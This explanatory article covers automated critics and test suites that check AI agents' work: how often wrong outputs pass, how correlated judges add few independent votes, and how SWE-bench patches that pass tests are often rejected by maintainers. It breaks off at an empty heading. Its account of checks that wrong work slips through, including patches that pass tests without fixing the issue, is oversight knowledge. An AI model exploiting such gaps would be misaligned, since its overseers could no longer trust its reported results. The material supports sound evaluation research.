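# Automated critics that check AI agents' work: how wrong outputs pass, and what occasional human feedback corrects

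## What an automated critic does and how it can be wrong

An automated critic is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that reads a piece of work, judges whether it is acceptable and often says what to change. The work usually comes from an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps by writing code, running it and searching through files. Agents produce more than people can read, so many systems use a critic to help decide which work goes forward. They also use automatic metrics, which are checks that a program computes without judgment, such as a test suite, an error code or a score on held-back data.

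Even when nobody is trying to fool them, critics reject some good work and pass some that is wrong. A wrong output that a critic or metric passes is called a false acceptance. False acceptances are often harder to notice than mistaken rejections, because people have less reason to check work that has been approved.

### The loop

Suppose a manager at a software company asks an agent for last year's revenue per customer in each region, excluding trial accounts. The agent is the generator, the model or agent whose output is checked. It writes and runs a script that produces a table with five rows. Automatic metrics then check whether the script finished without an error and whether the table has the right columns. Next, the critic receives the question, the script and the table, and returns a verdict. If it rejects the work, its comments go back to the generator, which revises the script and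 submits again. If it accepts, the table goes to the manager. Occasionally, a person reviews one of these analyses thoroughly.

*DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-analysis agent that first writes a summary of every data file. A planner model then proposes a step, a coder model turns the plan so far into a script, and the system runs it. A verifier model, which is the critic, returns "sufficient" or "insufficient". If it returns "insufficient", another model decides whether the plan needs a further step or contains a bad one. The system deletes a bad step and everything after it, then plans again from there, because direct repairs tended to become overcomplicated and fail again in the next round. The cycle ends when the verifier returns "sufficient" or the rounds run out. Nam and colleagues added the verifier because an earlier agent, Data Interpreter, judged correctness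 only by whether the code ran, and code can run without errors while answering the wrong question.

### What each check can detect

A metric measures only what it computes. An error code of zero means that the script ran to the end, and a passed column check means that the columns are there. A critic can check much more, but it relies on the text in its context and what it learned in training. DS-STAR's verifier gets the question, the plan, the script and the script's output, but not the data files or even the summaries of them that the planner gets.

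Now suppose the company's database marks trial accounts as "T0", while the agent's script removes accounts marked "trial". The filter matches nothing, so every trial account stays in and revenue per customer comes out too low. The script still finishes and produces five rows with the right columns, so the table passes the metrics. The critic finds a line of code that appears to remove trial accounts, as the manager asked, and the numbers are believable, so it passes the table too. The table is a well-formed output, meaning that it has the right format, runs and reads plausibly, whether or not it is correct.

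Errors like this are common. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples from business settings, such as a query that groups by the wrong key, or a report of total revenue when the decision depends on revenue per customer. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran DS-STAR on 1,054 data-analysis tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model, and audited the 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of those runs, about 70%, the agent delivered a wrong result with no sign of failure. The verifier may not have approved all of these results, since DS-STAR also stops when it runs out of rounds, so it wrongly accepted at most 405. In one of the paper's examples, the request was for two top-five rankings side by side, but the agent matched every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and delivered a clean table of 25 rows.

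Yan and colleagues' remedy was to add more program-computed checks during the analysis. Their system, RADAR, blocks the agent from combining two multi-row tables unless it states how the rows correspond or requests every combination. If the agent has already listed every value in a column, RADAR also blocks a filter for a value that is not on the list, which would catch the "trial" mistake. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, while errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The smaller drop is unsurprising, because a program can establish that a column contains no "trial", but determining whether the manager wanted that column requires reading the question.

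A second model helps less as a critic if it has the same gaps as the generator. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites work on test generation in which the errors of model-written verifiers clustered tightly, while human errors spread widely. Models acting as judges also favour their own outputs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that this preference is mostly legitimate, because stronger generators are also better judges, but that it does harm on the items the judge itself gets wrong.

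### Four outcomes and two rates

Measuring how good a critic is requires ground truth, an independent standard for which outputs are correct, such as expert labels or a hidden evaluator. Each verdict is then a correct acceptance, a correct rejection, a false acceptance (of a wrong output) or a false rejection (of a correct output).

Two rates summarise the boxes. The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the critic accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) also counts correct code as positive, but *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) counts buggy code as positive, so the names of the two rates are swapped there.

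If 60 of 100 outputs are correct, a critic that accepts 96% of the correct ones and 75% of the wrong ones will accept, on average, 57.6 correct outputs and 30 wrong ones. Its true positive rate is 96% and its true negative rate is 25%. About 66% of the outputs it accepts are correct, compared with 60% of all outputs before checking.

In general, if a share *p* of the outputs is correct, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

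*p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − TNR)),

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The impressive 96% does almost nothing here. Raise it to 100% and an accepted output is still correct only 67% of the time. Halve the false acceptances instead, from 30 to 15, and the figure goes to 79%. This critic's rejections are worth more than its acceptances, since 10 of the 12.4 outputs it sends back really are wrong. But the loop can waste even that. If a returned output comes back still wrong and faces the same 75% chance of acceptance, about 94% of the wrong outputs are through after two rounds.

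Critics can also reject many correct outputs. Mahmud's study tested twelve models on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Each pair had one correct and one buggy module, confirmed by simulation, and the models judged the modules one at a time against a written specification. Eleven of them accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but false rejections ranged from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. The table applies two models' rates from that study to the same mix of 60 correct and 40 wrong outputs.

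| Critic | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Share of accepted that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 57.6 | 30.0 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1, rates from Mahmud | 24.7 | 0.7 | 35.3 | 39.3 | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, rates from Mahmud | 58.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 38.6 | 98% |

Work that GPT-4.1 accepts is nearly always correct, but it also rejects more than half of the correct work, and each of those rejections can lead the generator to change something that was right. A justified rejection can also mislead. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but named the actual defect in only 41%. When the critic in a loop names the wrong defect, the generator would try to repair a fault that does not exist.

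These conditions were favourable, because the modules were short and the critic had the specification. On 42 designs that had both real and artificial bugs, the twelve models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, so testing a critic only on artificial bugs will make it look better than it is. Asking the same critic again did not help. Across five tries, three models gave the same verdict every time on 93–94% of modules, and majority voting never raised accuracy. Open-ended review may be different, because another pass can turn up something new. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a gain of up to 43.67% in F1 from merging several reviews of the same change. F1 is a score that combines bugs found with false alarms avoided.

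Even the wording of the request can change how often a critic wrongly accepts or rejects work. Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether short Python programs met their requirements. When asked only for a yes or no on one problem set, it wrongly rejected 35.9% of correct programs and wrongly accepted 3.7% of buggy ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, false acceptances fell nearly to zero, but false rejections rose to 87.9%. Across all five models in the study, almost half of the reasons for rejecting correct code were broad claims of faulty logic, often with no counterexample to check. Another 14% cited requirements that weren't in the task.

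Mahmud found that reasoning reduced false rejections. This result probably differs from Jin and Chen's because their prompts asked for the verdict first and the justification afterwards. In Mahmud's experiment, the gain came from putting the reasoning before the verdict, and an instruction to trace the logic did not improve accuracy when the verdict still came first. A critic's error rates are therefore specific to a model, prompt and kind of work, and someone has to measure them again when any of those changes.

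### Three uses of human feedback

Sparse human feedback means labels, corrections or advice that people give on a small share of outputs or at a few points in a task. People use it for three purposes that are easy to confuse: measuring the critic's error rates, correcting a single output, and changing the critic or the agent for later work.

In the trial accounts example, if the manager spots the mistake and fixes the table, that table is right, but next month's will have the same error. If the manager adds "T0 means trial" to the agent's standing instructions, later analyses improve. If an analyst labels 40 past analyses without looking at the critic's verdicts, and finds that the critic passed 12 of the 16 wrong ones, the analyses don't improve, but the company now knows roughly how much to trust the critic's approval.

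The true negative rate in that last case is only a rough estimate. The 40 outputs are a calibration set, a small set of human-labelled outputs for measuring a critic, and only the 16 wrong ones are used to estimate the true negative rate. The critic rejected 4 of those 16, which gives an estimate of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 49%.

Real calibration sets are often this small. In *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (2026), six people labelled 39 of a model judge's decisions, most of them chosen from contested or low-confidence cases. They reached a majority on 33, and the judge matched it on 26. The judge agreed with the majority on all 15 summaries and translations, but on only one of five document revisions. Five cases are too few to establish an error rate for revisions, but enough to show that more revisions should be labelled.

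### OpenAI's code critics and what came after

The modern code critic dates back to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on human ratings of its answers, but the raters were missing errors in code, so the team built CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes comments on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs, recorded them, and then rated several critiques of each program. The team used the ratings as feedback to train the critic for later work, and the known bugs to measure its performance.

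CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, the model also invented bugs much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and a spurious claim.

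McAleese and colleagues then gave contractors the critic's comments as a draft to edit, a form of feedback that corrects a single output. The contractors and critic together caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, though still more than people working unaided. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own, which suggests they mostly filtered out false alarms and did less about bugs the critic had missed.

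A controlled experiment later that year, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), had less encouraging results for humans and machines working together. In it, 29 developers looked for problems planted in small programs. Those who started from a ChatGPT review found a median of 50% of the problems, the same as those who started without one. The ChatGPT reviews already contained 42% on average, so the developers added very little, and they mostly commented on the lines the review had flagged.

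By October 2025, OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). The reviewer found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole codebase and could run code. The team still chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, arguing that developers ignore a noisy tool. Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. That is a respectable rate, but it doesn't include the bugs the reviewer missed, and Trębacz and colleagues warn about teams that treat a clean review as a guarantee.

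Adoption seems lower in open-source projects. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% from human reviewers. The unadopted suggestions were not always wrong. In a sample of 383 from AI reviewers, 28.7% were incorrect, and in another 24% the developer had fixed the problem some other way.

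The best evidence on missed bugs comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each with a bug that people later confirmed, and asked AI reviewers to examine the original change. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a model five months older. The paper gives a figure of 50% for human reviewers, but only because about half the bugs in the collection came from human review comments and half from later repairs. A more informative result is that Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. The benchmark does not count false alarms.

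The missed bugs are consistent with the critic's limited context and knowledge. Across six leading models, the reviewer opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Catching many of the missed bugs required knowledge of other parts of the codebase or of outside software. On two large private codebases, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines, detection dropped by up to 25.5%. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because the code comment and the change description both described behaviour that the code failed to deliver. As with the "trial" filter, the critic was reading text that described the correct behaviour.

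Reviewers ran the code they were reviewing in only about 8% of their turns, though running code can settle questions that reading it leaves open. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a claimed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some of them had been assigned to attack the claim. A single empirical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

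## Language models that judge feedback on student programs

Many kinds of work have no such test. Suppose a beginner's Python program should swap two variables but doesn't, and a tutoring model comments that Python needs a third variable to do it. The comment is wrong because Python can swap them in one line. But a student who follows the advice will pass every test, so only a reader who knows Python will catch the mistake.

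Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured how often critics catch bad comments on student code. They took 366 faulty programs from 69 high-school Python assignments and had 14 language models correct each program and comment on its mistakes line by line. The same models then acted as critics, marking every comment valid or invalid. For ground truth, the team used existing human labels of GPT-4's comments and spent about 200 person-hours labelling comments from five more models. Of the 5,973 labelled comments, 453 were invalid. Of these, 362 gave incorrect advice and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

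Most critics accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. The critics showed this bias even though they had the assignment, the test results and the generator's corrected program, and had to write an analysis before each verdict. Writing the analysis first reduced false rejections in Mahmud's chip-design study. The prompt attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, which may have encouraged agreement, but it also included a warning that they might be invalid.

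*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes similar leniency in an earlier study of 150 help requests from a beginners' programming course, in which GPT-4 rated feedback more favourably than human experts did.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides the problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Given 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid, a critic that accepts 96% of the valid ones and rejects 25% of the invalid ones gets about 907 verdicts right. Accepting every comment unread would get 925 right. Of the roughly 56 comments the critic rejects, 37 are valid. The worked example in the previous section used the same two rates, but 40% of the outputs there were wrong, so most of the rejections were justified.

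Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception among the 14, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest rate, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest. Its overall accuracy on the same 1,000 comments would be about 82%, so anyone choosing a critic by overall accuracy would pass over the one that rejected the most invalid comments.

### Majority votes and vetoes

An obvious remedy is to use several critics. Jain and colleagues tried to estimate each generator's accuracy, the share of its comments that were valid, and scored each method by its largest error across the six generators with human labels. The worst single critic was off by 17.6 percentage points because it was too harsh, estimating Qwen Coder Plus's accuracy at 75.2% when the true figure was 92.8%.

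A majority vote of all 14 critics was off by up to 14.8 points, largely because the critics returned no usable verdict in 9.7% of cases. For instance, they misquoted the comment or invented a label such as "partially valid". After the team repaired most of these cases with looser text matching, the largest error dropped to 4.8 points. The majority still rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

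Since the critics objected so rarely, Jain and colleagues then gave objections more weight by letting any four of the 14 veto a comment. The largest error fell to 2.8 points. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. It still depends on human labels, because the team needed ground truth to find that four was the best threshold.

The small error in the estimate also makes the veto look better than it is, since the veto still passes 69% of the invalid comments. In a batch of 1,000 comments with 75 invalid, it wrongly accepts about 52 and wrongly rejects about 42. These mistakes nearly cancel, so the estimated accuracy is only one point too high. For a generator that is right 70% of the time, they would not cancel, and the same veto would estimate its accuracy at about 88%.

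### Why extra votes add little

The veto would work much better if the critics made their mistakes independently. Fourteen independent critics that each accepted 96% of valid comments and caught 25% of invalid ones would together catch about 48% of invalid comments under the four-vote rule and reject almost no valid ones. The real critics made many of the same mistakes, and 26% of the invalid comments got past all 14 of them. Only about 2% would get past all 14 if the critics were independent.

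Majority voting would have worked poorly even if the critics had made their errors independently. When each critic misses three invalid comments in four, most of the panel will usually miss any given one, so a majority vote of independent critics would catch only about 4%. Majority voting works well when critics are usually right about each kind of output, and these critics were usually wrong about invalid comments.

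*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how far a critic's mistakes overlap when the same model votes repeatedly. It used a correlation that is 0 when votes go wrong independently and 1 when they always go wrong together. The models picked the better of two answers in 419 pairs designed to be misleading. Correlations between votes from the same model ranged from 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and from 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

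A standard formula from survey statistics turns such a correlation into a number of independent votes. If *n* votes have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth 1.04 votes.

Using different models helps, but less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. Each item had labels from 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel got 72.0% right and its best member got 71.8%, while independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated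 vote weighting closed at most 11% of this gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same kind of item were equivalent to between four and six independent votes.

The best models may share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. On a larger set, the errors of ten weaker judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, and the panel was equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. A panel with more independent votes can still be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined five of the weaker judges with six leading ones,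 the mixed panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

In these experiments, critics chose from fixed options. Kohli warns that the results may differ for open-ended work such as code review. That would fit the earlier finding that merging several reviews of one change can find more bugs.

### Correcting the estimate with human labels

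If people have labelled enough outputs to measure a critic's two rates, algebra can remove its bias from the estimated accuracy. The critic accepts a share TPR of the correct outputs and a share 1 − TNR of the wrong ones, so

share accepted = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − TNR).

Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (share accepted + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Suppose a critic accepts 96% of correct comments and rejects 25% of incorrect ones. If it accepts 94.5% of a generator's comments, the generator's estimated accuracy is (0.945 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.195 / 0.21, or about 93%.

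The correction magnifies small errors because it divides by the difference between the critic's true and false positive rates, which is only 21 points. This critic would accept 96% of the comments from a generator that was always right and 75% from one that was always wrong. If the share accepted is 95.5% instead of 94.5%, the estimated accuracy rises from 93% to almost 98%. An error in the critic's measured rates can also shift the estimate. If the share accepted is 94.5% but the true positive rate is 97% instead of 96%, the estimate drops from 93% to 89%.

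Jain and colleagues' third remedy, a regression, applies the same equation to every pairing of generator and critic at once. It uses 196 acceptance rates, from 14 generators and 14 critics, to estimate 14 accuracies and 28 critic rates. The estimates are fitted to reproduce the acceptance rates, with a penalty for departing from any human-measured figures. Without labels the regression fails, with a largest error of 15.8 points, because lenient critics and good generators can produce the same high acceptance rates. Labels for one generator make it about as good as the best vote, and labels for five reduce the error to 1.2 points.

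| Method | Use of human labels | Reported largest error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single critic | None | 17.6 |
| Majority of 14, before repairs | None | 14.8 |
| Majority of 14, after repairs | None | 4.8 |
| Veto by 4 of 14, after repairs | To choose the threshold | 2.8 |
| Regression | None | 15.8 |
| Regression | All comments from five generators | 1.2 |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks. Calibrating on five of the six generators leaves only one for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six single errors, not the largest of them. Each test also used about 4,700 to 5,100 human labels, which is not sparse feedback. And the generators were so similar in accuracy that critics were barely necessary. Guessing that the sixth generator is as accurate as the average of the other five, without running a critic, gives an average error of 2.3 points, which the regression beats,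 but not by much.

### How many labels the correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out how uncertain the corrected estimate is. Write *a* for the share accepted among *n* outputs, *A* for the corrected accuracy, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of correct and wrong outputs in the calibration set. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

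[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *A*)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*m*₀ + *A*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)².

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate, and Lee and colleagues adjust it slightly for small samples. In their simulations with 200 calibration labels, these intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals that ignored the critic's errors almost never contained it.

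The number of labels needed depends heavily on the critic. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the critic has a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70%, about 200 labels bring the interval's full width below ten points, though almost every output in that example is wrong. For a critic with rates of 96% and 25% and a generator that is right 93% of the time, the formula gives an uncertainty of about 15 points either way with a random calibration set of 200. Reducing that to five points takes about 1,600 labels, even with the best split between correct and wrong outputs and unlimited verdicts from the critic.

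Labelling a random sample of the generator's outputs would give the same precision with about 100 labels, so the critic saves no labelling here. Lee and colleagues show that for a critic with two equal rates to reduce the labelling needed, both rates must exceed about 85% when half the outputs are correct, which is the most favourable case, and about 95% when 93% are correct. None of the seven critics they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

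Even a perfect accuracy estimate doesn't identify or remove the wrong comments. If the critic accepts 945 of 1,000 comments and the corrected accuracy is 93%, about 53 of the accepted comments are wrong. A teacher who wanted to remove them would have to read about 18 accepted comments to find each one.

### When the generator changes

A calibration set would be worth the labeling effort if the labels could be reused for later generators. Reuse only works if the critic's two error rates stay the same across generators. Jain and colleagues assume they do, and call this a strong assumption. Lee and colleagues' correction can handle a new generator that is right more or less often, but it also requires those rates to stay the same.

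Jain and colleagues' own numbers give some reason for doubt. If the four-vote veto had performed at its average rates on GPT-4's comments, it would have overstated GPT-4's accuracy, which was 86.5%, by more than five points. Its largest error on any generator was 2.8 points, so its rates on GPT-4's comments must have differed from the average, possibly because GPT-4 wrote 40 of the 91 comments about code that didn't exist, which should be easier to catch.

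Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Variation in Verification*, where they had 15 models check one another's answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators tended to contradict themselves or make other surface errors. Strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, so the solution read well. The generator had much less influence on how often critics accepted correct solutions, which depended more on the difficulty of the problem. Critics often worked out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems they got it wrong and rejected a correct solution.

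The effect also appears outside mathematics. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that critics' accuracy scores depended on which model had written the flawed answers, although the ranking of the critics mostly stayed the same. So labels on an old generator's answers may still help in choosing a critic, even if they poorly predict how many errors it will miss.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested the assumption where companies are most likely to rely on it, in comparing a new version of a coding agent with the old one. Three fixed critics judged 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, on 250 issues. A patch counted as correct if it passed the project's tests. The critics accepted a larger share of the failed patches as the agents became more capable, even after Li accounted for which issues each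 agent had failed. When Li corrected the new version's score with error rates measured on the old version, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 points to 19.5.

The same small divisor, 0.21, can make a corrected estimate less accurate than the raw acceptance rate, because it magnifies the effect of any change in the critic's behaviour. Suppose the critic rejected 25% of the old generator's wrong comments but rejects only 15% of the new one's, and the new generator is right 93% of the time. The critic accepts 95.2% of the new generator's comments, which overstates the generator's accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting with the old rates gives 96.3%, an overstatement of 3.3 points.

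Li recommends labelling current outputs from both versions on the same tasks. Even then, adding the critic's verdicts to the labels from 80 tasks narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%.

### Newer critics

The 14 models in Jain and colleagues' study date from 2023 to 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about current critics. *CheckerBench* (2026) is a more recent benchmark in which agents write programs that scan code for a particular kind of bug. Claude Opus 5 acted as the critic, judging the agents' submissions against written rubrics, and three people labelled a sample of the same cases. Across 400 of these judgments, the critic accepted 267 of the 281 cases that the human majority accepted and rejected 101 of the 119 that the majority rejected, for a true positive rate of 95% and a true negative rate of 85%.

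With those rates the divisor is 0.80, so a one-point error in the share accepted becomes only 1.25 points. The improvement can't all be credited to the newer model, because the task was different and the critic had detailed rubrics. Mahmud's results also show that not all critics are agreeable, since eleven of the twelve in that study passed almost no buggy chip modules.

A critic with a good average score may also tend to miss a particular kind of error. Li, Liu and colleagues built pairs of answers in which one contained a known flaw, and kept the pairs that at least one critic had judged wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of the seven critics on these pairs, choosing the sound answer 89.7% of the time. When the flaw was a missing qualification, its accuracy was 59.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11.3 percentage points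 higher.

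## Code changes that pass the tests and are then read by maintainers

Tests check whether a program returns the expected value, however plausible the explanation that comes with it, so they ought to avoid much of the leniency that Jain and colleagues found in critics. But tests cover only the cases that somebody wrote down, and people who read the code afterwards often find problems in patches (sets of code changes) that passed.

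### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with a real issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees, as OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first set comes from the developers' fix, and its tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. The second set passes on both versions and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch must pass every test in both sets.

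In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 without major problems as SWE-bench Verified. But the developers wrote most of the tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests can miss mistakes in a different patch. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The code had to hand a database password to another program as text. The hidden test used a password that was already text, so it passed 25 patches that don't convert the password and fail when it is a number.

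### Patches that maintainers would not merge

METR is a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its runs passed the tests that came with the developers' fixes. METR staff then examined one patch for each of 15 issues and judged none ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 patches passed the tests. One of the four got the core function wrong, which makes it a false acceptance. The other three got it right, but all four had too few tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to get a passing patch ready to merge, while the original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do the whole task.

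Four patches are too few to support a rate, but METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study with actual maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Two maintainers came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all now old models.

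METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch, though they could sometimes have guessed from the style. They knew the patches had passed a set of tests but couldn't run any themselves. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

On average, the share of issues resolved was 34.9 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the benchmark's tests. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, the gap was 24.2 points. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of all the models' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 39% of those that passed.

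Not all of the other 61% were wrong outputs. Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for instance because it ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two make a patch wrong. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches from it that had passed without properly fixing the issue. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

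METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores, so minor objections don't seem to explain the gap.

### How consistent the maintainers were

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. That raises the 39% rate to about 58%, so maintainers would still reject about 42% of passing patches.

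This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from the previous section, with a true positive rate of 68% and a true negative rate of 100%, so it assumes that maintainers sometimes reject a good patch but never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, about half of the passing patches would have deserved merging. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%, so the corrected 58% could be anywhere from about 50% to 73%.

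The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because each had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch in response to comments before a project merges it. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its gap could reflect either the project's high standards or that reviewer's own.

Other reviewers disagree about as much. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers to each patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62%).

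### Wrong patches that pass

A more direct way to count false acceptances is to write better tests and regrade the same patches. Yu and colleagues did this for the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified. They first had GPT-5 write tests for code that the fix affected but the existing tests didn't run. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the original tests, and more tests to catch any faulty patches that the first added tests missed.

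The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%, and the top submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

Stronger tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests demanded incidental details of the developers' fix. They repaired those tests before reporting the 19.8%. Dropping the 53 tasks instead gives 15.2%. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the benchmark, rejected only 105 of the same patches, about 1%, so the estimate depends heavily on how thoroughly the patches are tested.

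Some wrong patches would have failed tests that the projects already had. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) covers 877 passing patches from three systems. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches failed. They also generated inputs that made 260 patches behave differently from the developers' fix. They checked 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. Eight of the 22 were wrong because they made an extra change to the program's behaviour.

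The 51 undecided cases show a limit of any such audit, since an issue often doesn't specify what the code should do with an unusual input. The recorded result of a test run can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues note that the UTBoost team changed the results of 79 Verified patches just by repairing the program that reads the test logs.

If a fifth of METR's passing patches were also wrong, false acceptances would account for roughly half of the 42% that maintainers would reject, and poor code quality would explain most of the rest. This estimate is rough because the models and projects were different.

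Adding a critic after the tests would catch some wrong patches. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 55 patches that had passed the original tests but failed strengthened ones. The models accepted the wrong patch in 290 of 495 reviews across three levels of reasoning effort. Many of the reviews that accepted a patch also described its defect.

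### Correct patches that fail

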